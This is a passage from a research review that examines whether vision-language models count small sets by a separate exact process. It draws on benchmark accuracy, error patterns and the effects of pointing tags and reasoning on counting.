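| Grok 4.20 | 3 (3–20) | 66% | 74% | 22% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6 (6–15) | 54% | 59% | 14% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 6 (6–7) | 52% | 62% | 11% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7 (6–9) | 48% | 66% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 7 (4–9) | 36% | 71% | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 (3–12) | 48% | 67% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 (6–50) | 72% | 74% | 24% |
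| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 150 (100–200) | 100% | 89% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 150 (50–200) | 96% | 92% | 51% |

Limits this far apart are hard to reconcile with accuracy breaking at about the same count in every model. Some of the models produce hidden reasoning before they answer, so not all of these limits reflect what a model can judge at a glance.

Grok 4.20's R80 of 3 seems to conflict with the statement by Jia and colleagues that every model is at ceiling up to four dots. Grok 4.20 was probably never tested on four dots. Its score of 63.9% on the main set fits 23 correct answers out of 36, and 36 pictures at four per count make nine counts. R80 can only be a count that the model was tested on. For the four models tested on the subset, the reported limits and interval ends include 3, 6, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40 and 50, but never 4 or 5. If Grok 4.20's test also skipped from three dots to six,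 an R80 of 3 means only that its accuracy fell below 80% somewhere between them. A single mistake at six would be enough, since three correct answers out of four is 75%.

Grok 4.20's limit of three is probably too low as well. On the 50 dot pictures that every model saw, it beat all five models with limits of 6 or 7. If its *w* were 0.13, it would have been right on only about 25% of the 36 main pictures, assuming the ninth count was 60. Six or seven is therefore a better supported low end for the range than three, and the best models' limits are about 20 to 25 times higher than that.

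The models with limits of 7 allow a rough test of the single estimator because they were tested on all eighteen counts. Their accuracy fell below 80% between seven and eight dots, which implies a *w* between 0.049 and 0.056 and predicts an average accuracy of 61% to 64% over the whole set. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 66%, GPT-5 mini 62.5% and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 59%. The same estimator would be right about 98% of the time with four dots, so it also accounts for the near-perfect accuracy up to four, and adding a separate exact process for small sets would barely improve accuracy in models like these.

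The size of the errors fits less well. The estimator should miss by 0.6 or 0.7 dots on average, but these three models missed by 1.1 to 1.3. Jia and colleagues found that every model mostly undercounts beyond its limit, which would make the errors larger. The models' estimates may therefore be biased as well as noisy.

Gemini 3.7 Flash doesn't look like an estimator. It was wrong on 8 of the 216 main pictures, whereas an estimator with a limit of 150 would have made almost no mistakes. A model that miscounted about one object in 670 would have the same limit and make about five mistakes, which is closer to the eight observed. Occasional errors unrelated to the number of objects would also explain the result.

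### Photographs of small sets

Photographs are a better test of whether accuracy breaks near four, because the models make enough mistakes on small sets for an advantage there to show. Jia and colleagues report accuracy at every count from 2 to 10, so we can fit the estimator to counts of 5 to 10 and extend its curve down to 2. A model with a separate exact process for up to four objects should do better on counts of 2 to 4 than the extended curve predicts.

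For Qwen3-VL-8B, with twenty photographs per count, a *w* of 0.092 gives the right average for five to ten objects:

| Objects | Qwen3-VL-8B | One estimator, *w* = 0.092 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 99% |
| 3 | 95% | 93% |
| 4 | 75% | 83% |
| 5 | 75% | 72% |
| 6 | 60% | 64% |
| 7 | 65% | 56% |
| 8 | 45% | 50% |
| 9 | 50% | 45% |
| 10 | 35% | 41% |

At each count, the number of photographs the model got right is within two of what the curve predicts. The model averaged 88% on two to four objects, slightly below the 92% that the curve predicts from its performance on larger sets. None of the other eight models did better on two to four objects than its curve for five to ten predicts.

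Averaged over the nine models, accuracy was 93% for two objects, 91% for three, 79% for four, 81% for five and 72% for six. The largest drop between neighbouring counts came between three and four, and accuracy didn't drop between four and five. But every model saw photographs from the same set, so a few hard photographs could lower the average at one count. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed two of the ten photographs with four objects and four of the ten with seven, but was right on every photograph of eight, nine or ten, so the number of objects alone can't explain its mistakes.

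Jia and colleagues report that several models' accuracy dips at six or seven objects and recovers at eight to ten, and they suggest that models recognise configurations instead of counting. The same dip would appear if the photographs with six or seven objects were harder. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy dips at seven, which makes this second explanation more plausible.

Errors unrelated to number also weaken the test for a break, because they lower accuracy on small sets and could hide a real advantage there. The results on photographs therefore don't rule out a separate process for small sets, but they provide no evidence for one.

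### Photographs of crowded scenes

On photographs of 8 to 80 objects, accuracy fell gradually as the number of objects rose. Gemini 3.7 Flash was right on 70% of photographs with 8 to 15 objects, 70% of those with 16 to 25, and 47.5%, 32.5% and 22.5% of those in the three higher bands. An estimator with a *w* of 0.024 would score about 93%, 69%, 48%, 32% and 23% at the middle of each band, which matches the last four bands almost exactly. On plain dots, the same model's limit implied a *w* of 0.0026, so by this measure it was about nine times less precise on the photographs.

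The mismatch in the lowest band probably has another cause. The model got 12 of those 40 photographs wrong and missed by more than eight objects on average, although none of them showed more than 15. Random noise in an otherwise accurate estimate does not produce such errors. The model and the people who labelled the photographs may have disagreed about what to count.

Even in the four bands that fit, the errors were three to five times larger than the estimator predicts. With 41 to 60 objects, it should miss by about one on average, but Gemini 3.7 Flash missed by 4.2. This could happen if the model counts clear scenes exactly and misjudges cluttered ones badly. An accuracy curve can therefore follow the formula closely even when the errors come from a different process than the one the formula describes.

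### Choosing among twelve numbers

NumerosityVLM, the benchmark by Fu and colleagues, has far more pictures per count but a coarser scale of twelve counts: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 11, 18, 29, 46, 74 and 100. The objects are apples, butterflies or human figures on a white background. Besides the two conditions that control total area and spacing, the benchmark has a baseline with fixed object size and random positions, and three progressively simpler versions of the baseline that replace the objects with flat coloured silhouettes, coloured dots or grey dots. Each combination of count, object and condition has 50 pictures, which makes 900 pictures per count and 10,800 in all.

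The four stronger models were right on 94.94% of pictures with one to four objects, 85.56% with 5 to 18, and 52.15% with 29 to 100. Accuracy varied much more between models than between types of picture. The four stronger models' average accuracy ranged only from 72% on silhouettes to 81% on grey dots.

The models chose their answers from the twelve numbers in the set, so these scores measure exact counting only where the options are consecutive numbers. Three objects require an exact count because the neighbouring options are two and four, but for 74 objects the neighbours are 46 and 100, so any estimate from about 60 to 87 leads to the right choice. Fu and colleagues also asked the question without options, but they published no accuracy figures for that version because some replies were cut off before they reached a number.

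The wide gaps make the decline more informative than it first appears. At three objects, an estimate has to be off by 17% before a neighbouring option is closer. At 74 it has to be 19% too low or 18% too high. If noise really grew in proportion to number, 74 should be at least as easy as three. The comparison for all twelve options is as follows:

| Objects | Four stronger models | One estimator, *w* = 0.086 |
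|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 95% | 95% |
| 5–18 | 86% | 95% |
| 29–100 | 52% | 97% |

An unbiased estimator with a constant Weber fraction fits the small sets but predicts no decline. This rules out a single estimator that obeys Weber's law at every number, as the results from Revkin's participants did.

A single estimator that falls further below the true number as sets grow would explain much of the decline, so the results don't show that a second process takes over at five. In the highest band, the normalised error averaged about 0.17 over all answers. Since 48% of answers were wrong, the wrong ones must have missed by about 35% of the true number on average. That is roughly the distance to the next option down, which is 38% for 74 objects and 26% for 100. Fu and colleagues report that all the models undercount above 50 objects, and people undercount large sets too.

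Other evidence points to relative errors that grow with number. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues, 2025) tested four open models on synthetic pictures of up to 50 objects. On coloured backgrounds, the smaller of two Qwen models was off by an average of 4% of the true number for sets below ten, 15% for 20 to 29 objects, and 45% for 40 to 50. Some increase from the lowest band is expected, because rounding to whole numbers removes many small errors there. Above about twenty objects, though, an unbiased estimator with a constant *w* would have nearly constant relative errors. The larger Qwen model came closer to that, with average errors of 14% for 20 to 29 objects and 17% for 40 to 50. Because the paper groups counts in tens, its results can't show whether anything changes near four.

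The assumption that noise grows in proportion to magnitude, known as scalar variability, may also be wrong for the networks themselves. *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* (2026), a preregistered study of transformers, the type of network these language models are built on, concludes that their representations of magnitude lack scalar variability. The study concerns internal representations rather than answers about pictures, but it is another reason to treat a constant *w* as a convenient starting point and not as an established property of models.

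### One model family, several limits

If a model switches processes at a fixed count, its limit should be about the same for different kinds of pictures. Several groups have tested Qwen3-VL-8B, so we can compare its limits across their tests. In the table below, only the limit for plain dots from Jia and colleagues was measured directly. The others are the limits that an unbiased estimator with the same average score would have.

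| Pictures | Score | 80% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of 2–10 objects (Jia and colleagues) | 66% | about 4 |
| Small black dots, 1–10 (Che and colleagues) | 73% | 4 to 5 |
| Shapes in mixed colours, 1–9 (El-Shangiti and colleagues) | 79% | about 5 |
| Objects on textured backgrounds, up to 50 (Sengupta and colleagues) | 33% | 5 to 6 |
| Plain dots, 1–60 (Jia and colleagues) | 64% | 6 |

The conversions are rough, but the limits all fall between about four and six, a narrow range for such different pictures. These results alone might suggest a fixed capacity.

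Results for Qwen3-VL-32B make that less likely. Its limit on plain dots is 7. Jia and colleagues also showed it sixteen pictures of circles, squares and triangles in six colours, with 8, 15, 25 or 40 shapes in each, and it was right on fourteen. An estimator with a limit of 7 would be right on about 41% of such pictures, or six or seven of the sixteen. It would need a limit near 30 to get fourteen right. Qwen3-VL-8B gained nothing from the variety and was right on six, about as expected from its limit on plain dots. Sixteen pictures are few, but the larger model's score is too far above the six or seven expected to be luck.

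On the Go boards that Pang and colleagues used, Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy was near chance above eight stones. An unbiased estimator with a limit of five and noise that grows in proportion to number would still be right 58% of the time at eight, so such noise can't explain this steep a fall. This is the clearest sign of an abrupt drop in a commercial-scale model. However, the same model counted coloured shapes well beyond eight, so the boards or the row-by-row checks requested in the prompt are a more likely cause than a general limit on number.

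NumerosityVLM adds little to this comparison. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 84% on it and the four-billion-parameter version scored 78%, but Fu and colleagues don't report a count limit for either model. Even if they did, the twelve options would make it hard to compare with the other limits.

### How to test for a real break

A convincing test would measure accuracy at every count from one to at least ten, with many pictures at each. Suppose a smooth curve predicts 93% accuracy at five objects, and a break would lower that to 80%. With twelve pictures, the expected scores would be about eleven correct without a break and about ten with one, a difference chance could easily produce. With 200 pictures, they would be 186 and 160. NumerosityVLM has enough pictures at each count it includes, but it leaves out 6, 8, 9 and 10, so it can't show what happens just after the supposed boundary.

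The pictures also have to be hard enough. A model that counts sixty plain dots correctly will get four right whether or not it has a special process for small sets. Smaller, fainter or more cluttered objects would make estimates less precise. A model with a single estimator should then start to miscount three and four objects as well, while one with a separate exact process might still count them correctly.

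With one change, Revkin's comparison would work for models. A tester could show 1 to 8 objects with those eight numbers as the options, and 10 to 80 objects with only the tens. A constant *w* again predicts equal accuracy on the two sets. The twelve options in NumerosityVLM happen to provide a partial version of this test, which the models failed. But a gap in accuracy between small and large sets shows only that Weber's law does not hold across the whole range. To find where the change happens, the tester would need to try sets in between, such as 2 to 16 in steps of two and 3 to 24 in steps of three.

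The most direct test is to fit both kinds of explanation to the same answers. A fair one-process model would let the spread grow faster or slower than the number and would allow for undercounting:

average answer = *an*ᵇ and spread = *wn*ᶜ

A two-process model would use one set of values up to some count *k* and another set above it. Both models should include a small chance of errors unrelated to number, because otherwise a few mislabelled pictures could look like a failure on small sets. Because the two-process model has more adjustable values, it will always fit at least as well as the one-process model, so the comparison should use pictures not used in the fitting.

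Choosing *k* from the data can mislead, because even a smooth process will produce an apparent break somewhere by chance. The tester can check for this by simulating many sets of answers from the fitted one-process model, finding the best break in each, and counting how often it improves the fit as much as the break in the real data does. Each AI model and each type of picture needs its own fit, because pooling models with different limits would make any real break look more gradual.

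The main results from the groups led by Jia, Fu, Pang, Che and Sengupta include no such comparison. Researchers who fit psychological curves to networks may fit only one kind. *A Rate-Distortion Perspective on the Emergence of Number Sense* (2025), for example, trained an image model without labels, used its internal states to judge whether a picture held more or fewer objects than a reference number, and estimated a Weber fraction from those judgements. The Weber fraction measures how precise the model is, but researchers can't use it to detect a break unless they also fit a curve that contains one.

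Che and colleagues may already have some of the necessary data. They tested each model on 2,000 pictures of one to ten dots, enough for about 200 at each count, but published only the overall averages. Accuracy at each count would show whether the discontinuity they describe is sharper than the formula predicts.

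## Whether errors on small and large sets differ in kind

Models' wrong answers show more than their accuracy does about whether they fail differently on small and large sets. If models subitize as people do, they should rarely miscount sets of up to four objects, and their few mistakes on those sets should look different from their mistakes on sets of thirty.

### Familiar things with an unusual number of parts

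Some of the worst counting scores come from very small sets. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) changed the number of parts in pictures of familiar things, usually by one. The pictures included 23 birds with three legs, 68 mammals with five legs, an Adidas logo with four stripes, flags with an extra or missing star, and chessboards with a piece missing. They asked five models released in 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) neutral questions, such as how many legs the animal had.

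All five models answered every question about the unedited pictures correctly. On the edited ones, they were right 17% of the time, and 76% of their answers gave the usual number. They averaged 11% on the six counting tasks. The seventh task raises the overall figure because it asks yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, where guessing scores 50%. On the animal pictures, the models were right 2% of the time and gave the normal number of legs 94% of the time. Zhou and colleagues found the same error with three-legged ostriches in much smaller models.

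A perfect score on the unedited pictures is therefore not evidence of counting, because a model that recognises a dog can answer "four" without counting its legs.

Vo and colleagues tested how much recognition contributes by removing cues to the familiar thing, for example by cropping the animals to their legs. Accuracy rose from 17% to 38%, and the share of answers giving the usual number fell from 76% to 35%. But other wrong answers also rose, from 7% to 27%, because reliance on the expected number had been masking ordinary miscounts.

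A separate experiment on the animals shows this more clearly. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 and o4-mini labelled examples and a hint that the animal had an unusual number of legs. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 10% to 61%. The share of o4-mini's answers that gave the normal number fell from 97% to 13%, but its accuracy reached only 8%, as nearly four in five of its answers were some other wrong number.

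The researchers also tested a small open model, LLaVA-OneVision, which answered "four" for 99% of five-legged mammals. On pictures of either four or five plain rectangles, which have no usual number, it was right 66% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. Expecting four legs explains why its errors on the animals all went the same way, but the model was poor at telling four from five even without that expectation.

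An expectation can also come from the picture itself. In one task, the number of shapes in each cell of a grid followed a regular pattern, except in one cell. When asked about that cell, the models were right 22% of the time, and 43% of their answers were the number that would have fit the pattern. The researchers had invented the patterns, so the models could not have memorised them.

These errors are not confined to small sets. All five models gave the usual number when they counted 32 pieces on a chessboard that had 31 and 13 stripes on an American flag that had 14. A later model, GPT-5, was right on 85% of the questions about chess and xiangqi (Chinese chess) pieces but only 5% of those about animal legs. Some of the board questions asked about a single type of piece, so not all the correct counts were large. Even so, the gap is the opposite of what we would expect if larger sets were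 harder to count.

People make the same mistake when they have to hurry. When Vo and colleagues showed people the edited animals for a fifth of a second, they were right half the time and gave the normal number of legs 34% of the time. With two seconds, they were right 94% of the time. Burr and colleagues found that people named two or three dots almost perfectly after a similarly brief look. Most of the edited animals had five legs, just beyond the usual human limit for subitizing, so expectation may not be the only reason the animals were harder to count than the dots.

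### Errors that depend on what the objects are

Models also miscount a few apples scattered over a white background. Expectation can't explain these mistakes, since such a picture has no usual number of apples. In *Visual enumeration remains challenging for multimodal generative AI*, Testolin, Hou and Zorzi (2025) found that even the most advanced models they tested could not reliably name the number of objects in a picture.

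An earlier version of the work, *Visual Enumeration is Challenging for Large-scale Generative AI* (Testolin, Hou and Zorzi, 2024), describes the errors of older models in detail. It tested four models on pictures of up to ten apples, people, butterflies, dots or pieces of clip art. Two of them, ViLT and BLIP-2, were right less than 30% of the time and sometimes miscounted a single object. They also often gave certain answers, such as four and six, whatever the picture showed. This is the same kind of error whether the picture contains two objects or nine.

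GPT-4V and an early Gemini did much better, at 74% and 71%, and often made no mistakes up to four. But even these models, whose scores were the most human-like, could reliably name numbers only up to six by the criteria psychologists use with children. Children typically have no such limit, because once they have learned the first three or four numbers, they grasp how counting works and can apply it to any number.

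People's errors follow much the same pattern whatever they are looking at. To test whether this is also true of models, Testolin and colleagues tabulated how often each model gave each answer at each true number, and compared the tables for different kinds of object. For ViLT, the two least similar tables had a correlation of only 0.04, so its mistakes depended strongly on the kind of object. The lowest correlation was 0.27 for BLIP-2, 0.70 for Gemini and 0.87 for GPT-4V. The high correlations don't necessarily mean that the errors were similar, because two tables full of correct answers will resemble each other even if their few errors have nothing in common.

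These better models' errors did not clearly follow Weber's law either. The spread of GPT-4V's answers grew in proportion to the number of objects for people, butterflies and clip art, but more slowly for dots. Gemini's answers showed no regular pattern for most kinds of object.

Newer models' errors on photographs of four objects are larger than noisy estimation predicts, which is evidence that they have another cause. On the photographs used by Jia and colleagues, wrong answers for four objects were off by about 2.2 on average across the nine models, compared with only 1.2 or 1.3 for five, six or seven objects. The estimator that fitted Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy, with a Weber fraction of 0.092, would miscount four objects by two or more in about one of every 20,000 pictures. The model itself was wrong on five of twenty photographs of four objects, and its errors totaled about twelve objects.

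As with the crowded photographs, the models' counts may have differed from the human labels because only one of them included something like a reflection or a half-hidden object. Such errors depend on the scene and could occur with any number of objects.

### Undercounting and round numbers

Fu and colleagues found undercounting above 50 objects in NumerosityVLM. This undercounting tends to begin at higher numbers in stronger models, which is hard to reconcile with a change of process at four objects.

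The test itself creates part of this undercounting. The largest of its twelve answer options was 100, so a wrong answer for 100 objects could only be too low. The options average 25, so a model that picked at random would, on average, answer 49 too low for 74 objects, 75 too low for 100, and too high for small sets. This bias matters most for the weaker models, which kept repeating a few answers whatever the picture showed.

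The results for 74 objects are more informative, because a model could choose an answer that was too high (100) or too low (46), and 100 is slightly closer. The models that Jia and colleagues tested also undercounted, and they had no options to choose from. Undercounting is therefore real, but it is probably less pronounced than the NumerosityVLM results suggest.

Large sets are usually denser, but density alone seems to affect accuracy little. Fu and colleagues found that the stronger models scored 77.7% on crowded pictures and 77.8% on ordinary ones, and the weaker models also showed no reliable difference. The objects in both sets of pictures stayed at least five pixels apart, so this test did not cover overlap. Overlap clearly does reduce accuracy, as Budny and colleagues found with irregular shapes.

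Some models also give certain numbers unusually often. The newsletter article *How AI Counts Things* reports a test of models from three companies on pictures of dots. Grok's most common answer was 25 for every true number from 25 to 35. Gemini and Llama also repeated particular numbers, though they moved between them in smaller steps. This evidence is informal, but it suggests another possible source of undercounting. A model that always answered 25 over that range would be right at 25 and ten too low at 35, with an average undercount of five, so repeating one answer can look like a general tendency to undercount.

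Round answers can also inflate exact-match accuracy. Suppose an estimator with a Weber fraction of 0.05 is shown 50 dots. If it rounds to the nearest whole number, it is exactly right 16% of the time. If it rounds to the nearest five, it is right 68% of the time, although its estimates are no more precise. With 52 dots, rounding to the nearest five would always give the wrong answer. All dot counts above 12 in the main test by Jia and colleagues are multiples of five, so the test would have overstated the accuracy of any model that rounds this way.

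The newsletter compares the models' rounding with recent findings about people. In *Decision-level processes in rapid numerosity estimation*, Solstad, Kaspersen, Romijn and colleagues (2026) found that people briefly retain a visual memory of the dots, which they can compare with earlier displays, split into groups or count. Seeing labelled examples changed people's estimates and how widely they varied. In *Comparative judgements and higher cognitive processes in human numerosity estimation*, apparently an earlier version of the work, people described such strategies in interviews even though each display lasted only a tenth of a second.

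The newsletter describes rounding, but its example from the study fits anchoring better, since the participant could not get away from a first guess of 34, which is not a round number. The study does weaken the common assumption that human estimates come from one noisy sense of quantity. If people compare, group and count during a brief glance, their errors on large sets come from a mixture of strategies. A model's errors could therefore differ from a simple estimator's without making the model less human-like.

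### Omitted, doubled and invented objects

A single number can't show which objects a model missed. If a model marks each object as it counts, though, its marks can be compared with the true positions. Jia and colleagues let models give coordinates for the objects, drew a numbered tag at each point and returned the picture for checking. They then classified the tags as follows:

1. Measure the distance from every tag to every object's true position.
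2. Pair tags with objects, one to one, so that the total distance is as small as possible. A tag and an object can't form a pair if they are too far apart. The cutoff is half the typical distance between neighbouring objects in that picture, and at least 15 pixels.
3. Call an object without a tag omitted.
4. Call a leftover tag doubled if it lies within the cutoff of an object that already has one, and invented if it is near no object.

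The table gives the rates per 100 true objects, for dots and crowded photographs combined. The last column, the total number of tags, is 100 minus the omitted objects plus the doubled and invented tags.

| Model | Omitted | Doubled | Invented | Total tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 14.5 | 1.3 | 12.6 | 99.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.1 | 1.4 | 22.4 | 101.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 27.6 | 3.9 | 21.2 | 97.5 |
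| Qwen3-VL-32B | 30.8 | 29.7 | 85.7 | 184.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 46.6 | 10.6 | 45.3 | 109.3 |
| Grok 4.5 | 47.4 | 10.2 | 100.4 | 163.2 |
| Grok 4.20 | 69.1 | 2.9 | 52.7 | 86.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78.0 | 8.1 | 55.2 | 85.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 79.4 | 2.2 | 31.9 | 54.7 |

Most of the errors don't show in the totals. Gemini 3.7 Flash placed almost exactly as many tags as there were objects, but it missed one object in seven and put about as many tags in the wrong places. Qwen3-VL-32B and Grok 4.5 placed far too many tags, partly because models sometimes continue an evenly spaced row of points across the picture regardless of what is there.

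Many "invented" objects are probably real ones that the model located inaccurately. A tag that lands just outside the cutoff counts as both an omission and an invention, even though the model may have seen the object. Raising the cutoff by half reduced Claude Sonnet 5's inventions from 55 to 34 per 100 objects and its omissions from 78 to 67. The distinction between doubled and invented tags depends even more on the cutoff. For Grok 4.5, the same change raised doubled tags from 10 to 33 and lowered invented ones from 100 to 57.

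The firmest result is that models that point precisely skip objects far more often than they count them twice. In the crowded photographs, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite skipped 38 objects per 100 and counted 4 twice, while Gemini 3.1 Pro skipped 29 and counted 2 twice. Jia and colleagues note that children also lose their place more often than they double count. On pictures of five to sixty plain dots, Flash-Lite skipped only 15 per 100. The photographs held more objects on average, which may explain some of the gap, but clutter and the approximate positions marked by human annotators probably contribute too.

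Skipping can also happen without tags. In one example from *How AI Counts Things*, Grok divided 26 dots into five regions, counted 4, 5, 6, 5 and 3, and correctly added these to get 23. When the testers coloured the dots in groups, it counted 26.

None of this shows whether models make different kinds of mistakes on small and large sets. The published rates combine all set sizes, and the photographs of two to ten objects came without the objects' true positions, so the researchers could not classify tags on them. The tags may also be weak evidence about the answers models give without tagging. On the crowded photographs, the number of tags matched the model's direct answer in only 10% to 53% of cases, depending on the model.

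### A five-legged dog and 75 dots

Suppose a model answers "four" when asked how many legs a five-legged dog has, and "70" when asked how many dots are in a picture of 75. The first answer is too low by one and the second by five, but relative to the true number, the error on the dog is three times as large (20% against 7%).

If a model consistently says that a five-legged dog has four legs, noise can't explain the error. An estimator that is equally likely to err high or low would answer "four" less than half the time, however imprecise it was, and would answer "six" just as often. The five models that Vo and colleagues tested gave the normal number for 94% of the altered animals. To confirm that the error comes from expecting a dog to have four legs, a tester could replace the legs with five plain bars and check whether the model then answers "five".

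A model might answer "70" to a picture of 75 dots for several reasons. An unbiased estimator with a Weber fraction of 0.05 would answer 70 or lower about 12% of the time. The model might also undercount consistently, be biased toward round numbers or skip five dots. Showing it 77 dots many times would help distinguish these causes. A noisy estimator would give answers on both sides of 77, a model that always undercounts by the same proportion would answer about 72, and a model biased toward 70 would answer "70" again. Checking the model's tags against the dots would also help, but the total number of tags would not. Seventy tags could mean that the model found 70 dots and missed five, or that it found 65, missed ten and invented five.

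These two errors differ in kind, but both occur in small and large sets. A model that answers 32 for a chessboard with 31 pieces makes the same error as in the dog example. A model that sees two overlapping shapes as one will undercount whether the set has three shapes or thirty. Set size does affect how often each error has a chance to occur. Familiar things mostly have few parts, so many of the errors caused by expectation occur on small sets. In a larger set, a model has more objects to skip and more opportunities to give a rough or rounded answer.

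To separate the effect of set size from that of expectation, a tester would need to vary both. For small sets, the rectangles that Vo and colleagues used for comparison show how a model handles four and five when neither is the usual number. For large sets, the tester could show 31 chess pieces on a board and the same pieces scattered over a blank background. If the model answers 32 only for the board, expectation is the cause. If it is equally wrong on both, the number of pieces or their appearance is a better explanation.

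## Whether reasoning, pointing and marking extend exact counting

Budny and colleagues argue that models miscount large sets because they cannot go through a picture object by object. If that is right, giving a model a way to do this should improve its large counts and not change its small ones. Researchers have tried letting models mark the objects, asking them to reason in writing, and training them to point. Some models then made almost no errors on sets larger than any they had trained on, while others got much worse at counting.

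### Counting with numbered tags

Jia and colleagues wrote a program that lets a model mark a picture, much as a child touches each cracker on a table. The program can't recognise objects and only draws what the model asks for. It works as follows:

1. The model looks at the picture and replies with coordinates for the objects it sees, as many as it likes at once.
2. The program draws a numbered tag at each point and returns the picture.
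3. It asks whether every tag is on a different object, whether any object is still untagged, and whether two tags share an object.
4. The model adds tags or gives its answer. After six rounds it has to answer.

In some versions the model could also zoom in, grey out objects it had counted, or lay a coordinate grid over the picture.

The table lists the models from most to least precise at pointing. Pointing error is the typical distance between a tag and its object, in thousandths of the picture's shorter side. The next three columns give the exact-counting range, R80, on plain dots. The last column shows, in percentage points, how tags changed accuracy on the 50 pictures of dots that every model saw. An asterisk means the 95% interval excludes zero.

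| Model | Pointing error | R80, direct answer | R80, written reasoning | R80, tags | Change with tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.6 | 150 | 80 | 100 | −6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 5.1 | 7 | 15 | 20 | +14* |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 8.7 | 7 | 7 | 12 | −12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.7 | 150 | 150 | 100 | 0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 11.9 | 6 | 5 | 10 | −14* |
| Grok 4.5 | 29.4 | 6 | 10 | 6 | −26* |
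| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33.9 | 20 | 20 | 20 | −10 |
| Grok 4.20 | 34.1 | 3 | 10 | 10 | −16* |
| GPT-5 mini | 40.4 | 7 | 7 | 3 | −30* |

Only Flash-Lite clearly gained on these pictures. Its accuracy rose from 36% to 50% with tags and to 58% with tags and zoom. GPT-5 mini lost the most because it pointed imprecisely. On evenly spaced dots, its tags typically landed 40 pixels from the centre of a disc, well outside the disc's 14-pixel radius, while Flash-Lite's landed about 3 pixels from the centre. Precise pointing seems necessary for tags to help, but it isn't enough. Gemini 3.7 Flash pointed most precisely but couldn't improve, because it already counted all 50 pictures correctly without tags.

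Qwen3-VL-32B's range grew even though its accuracy on the shared pictures fell, probably because those pictures include a larger share of big sets. On all 216 plain dot pictures, its accuracy rose from 66% to 76%, but its average error also rose, from 1.3 dots to 14.4. With the tags, the model gave exact answers for many pictures where it had been slightly off, but it occasionally listed a string of coordinates running across the picture and gave a total that was far off.

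To check whether models use the tags, Jia and colleagues secretly removed one correctly placed tag before returning the picture. Gemini 3.7 Flash put it back in 84% of cases, Flash-Lite in 57% and GPT-5 mini in 33%. The two Gemini models' final answers nearly always matched the number of visible tags, so models that point well do get their totals from the tags.

Tags also changed which arrangements Flash-Lite counted most accurately. When it answered directly, it was right on 51% of evenly spaced arrays, 58% of random ones and 67% of clustered ones. With tags, the order reversed, and accuracy was 90%, 79% and 71%. Children also count neat rows more accurately than scattered objects, so the reversal suggests that the tags replaced an estimate with a count rather than just making the estimate more precise.

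Listing the locations seems to matter more than seeing the tags. In 11 of 15 comparisons, models did at least as well when they wrote out coordinates without seeing them drawn as they did with tags. Flash-Lite did no better when it had to place one tag at a time and look at each result (51% right) than when it could place many at once (54%). Tags didn't reliably improve any model's counts on crowded photographs.

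### What tags do to small sets

In the photographs of 2 to 10 objects, tags changed the nine models' accuracy by between −3 and +7 points for two to four objects, and by between −9 and +13 points for five to ten. With tags, Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy rose from 87% to 88% on the smaller sets and from 61% to 74% on the larger ones.

This fits the idea that only larger sets need a procedure, but other explanations fit too. The models were already right on about 87% of the photographs with two to four objects, so they had little room to improve on those. Where tags made counting worse, as with GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-VL-8B, larger sets gave the models more objects to mark wrongly.

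A bad procedure can also make a model miscount small sets that it counts correctly without one. Without tags, GPT-5 mini was near-perfect up to four dots. With tags, its range was 3, which means it got at least three of the twelve four-dot pictures wrong.

### Written and hidden reasoning

Jia and colleagues also asked the models to think step by step in writing before answering. This worked about as well as tags for Flash-Lite on dots, and much better on crowded photographs, where its accuracy rose from 23% to 41%. But the two Qwen models' accuracy on dots fell by 20 and 30 points.

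Gemini 3.7 Flash's range fell from 150 to 80 when it had to write out its reasoning. In six of its thirty replies on pictures of 80 to 200 dots, it counted row by row, and all six totals were exact. In the other 24, it divided the picture into regions, estimated each one and added the estimates. Only eight of these 24 totals were exact, and the 24 totals were on average about seven too low. Most of the written reasoning was therefore estimation, and if a model undercounts each region, the errors add up.

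The six perfect scores don't prove that counting by rows would have worked on the other pictures. Half of the thirty pictures had evenly spaced dots and half had randomly placed ones, and the model may have counted by rows only where the rows were clear.

Several models also do hidden reasoning before a "direct" answer, so Jia and colleagues repeated the direct test with that reasoning switched off. Flash-Lite's range shrank from 7 to 4 and GPT-5 mini's from 7 to 2. Gemini 3.7 Flash's reasoning cannot be switched off, but on the lowest setting its range fell from 150 to 120.

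Flash-Lite's drop may be due to chance. The interval for its original range was 4 to 9, and its accuracy over all the dot pictures rose from 53% to 60%. GPT-5 mini's drop is more convincing, because its accuracy on dots also fell, from 58% to 38%. A range of 2 means it miscounted at least three of the twelve pictures with three dots. People recognize three dots at a glance, but GPT-5 mini apparently needed some reasoning to count them reliably.

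Switching off reasoning lowered GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 69% to 58% on photographs of 2 to 10 objects, but raised it from 12% to 19% on photographs of 8 to 80. This looks like the pattern Burr and colleagues found in distracted people, who lost precision on small sets but not on large ones. However, the resemblance is weak evidence of two mechanisms. Accuracy on the crowded photographs started at 12%, so it could not have fallen much, and Burr's group measured the spread of people's answers, which can reveal a loss of precision that exact-match accuracy would miss.

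### Reasoning tokens as a counterpart of response time

If a model counts during its hidden reasoning, it should reason for longer when there is more to count. Wick used the number of reasoning tokens as the equivalent of human response time. In one experiment, models looked for a red T among other letters. When the other letters were all black, adding more of them barely changed the number of tokens. When some were red Ls, so colour alone did not identify the target, GPT-5.5 used about five more tokens for each extra letter on pictures that contained the target. Across sixteen conditions, its token use correlated at 0.73 with people's response times.

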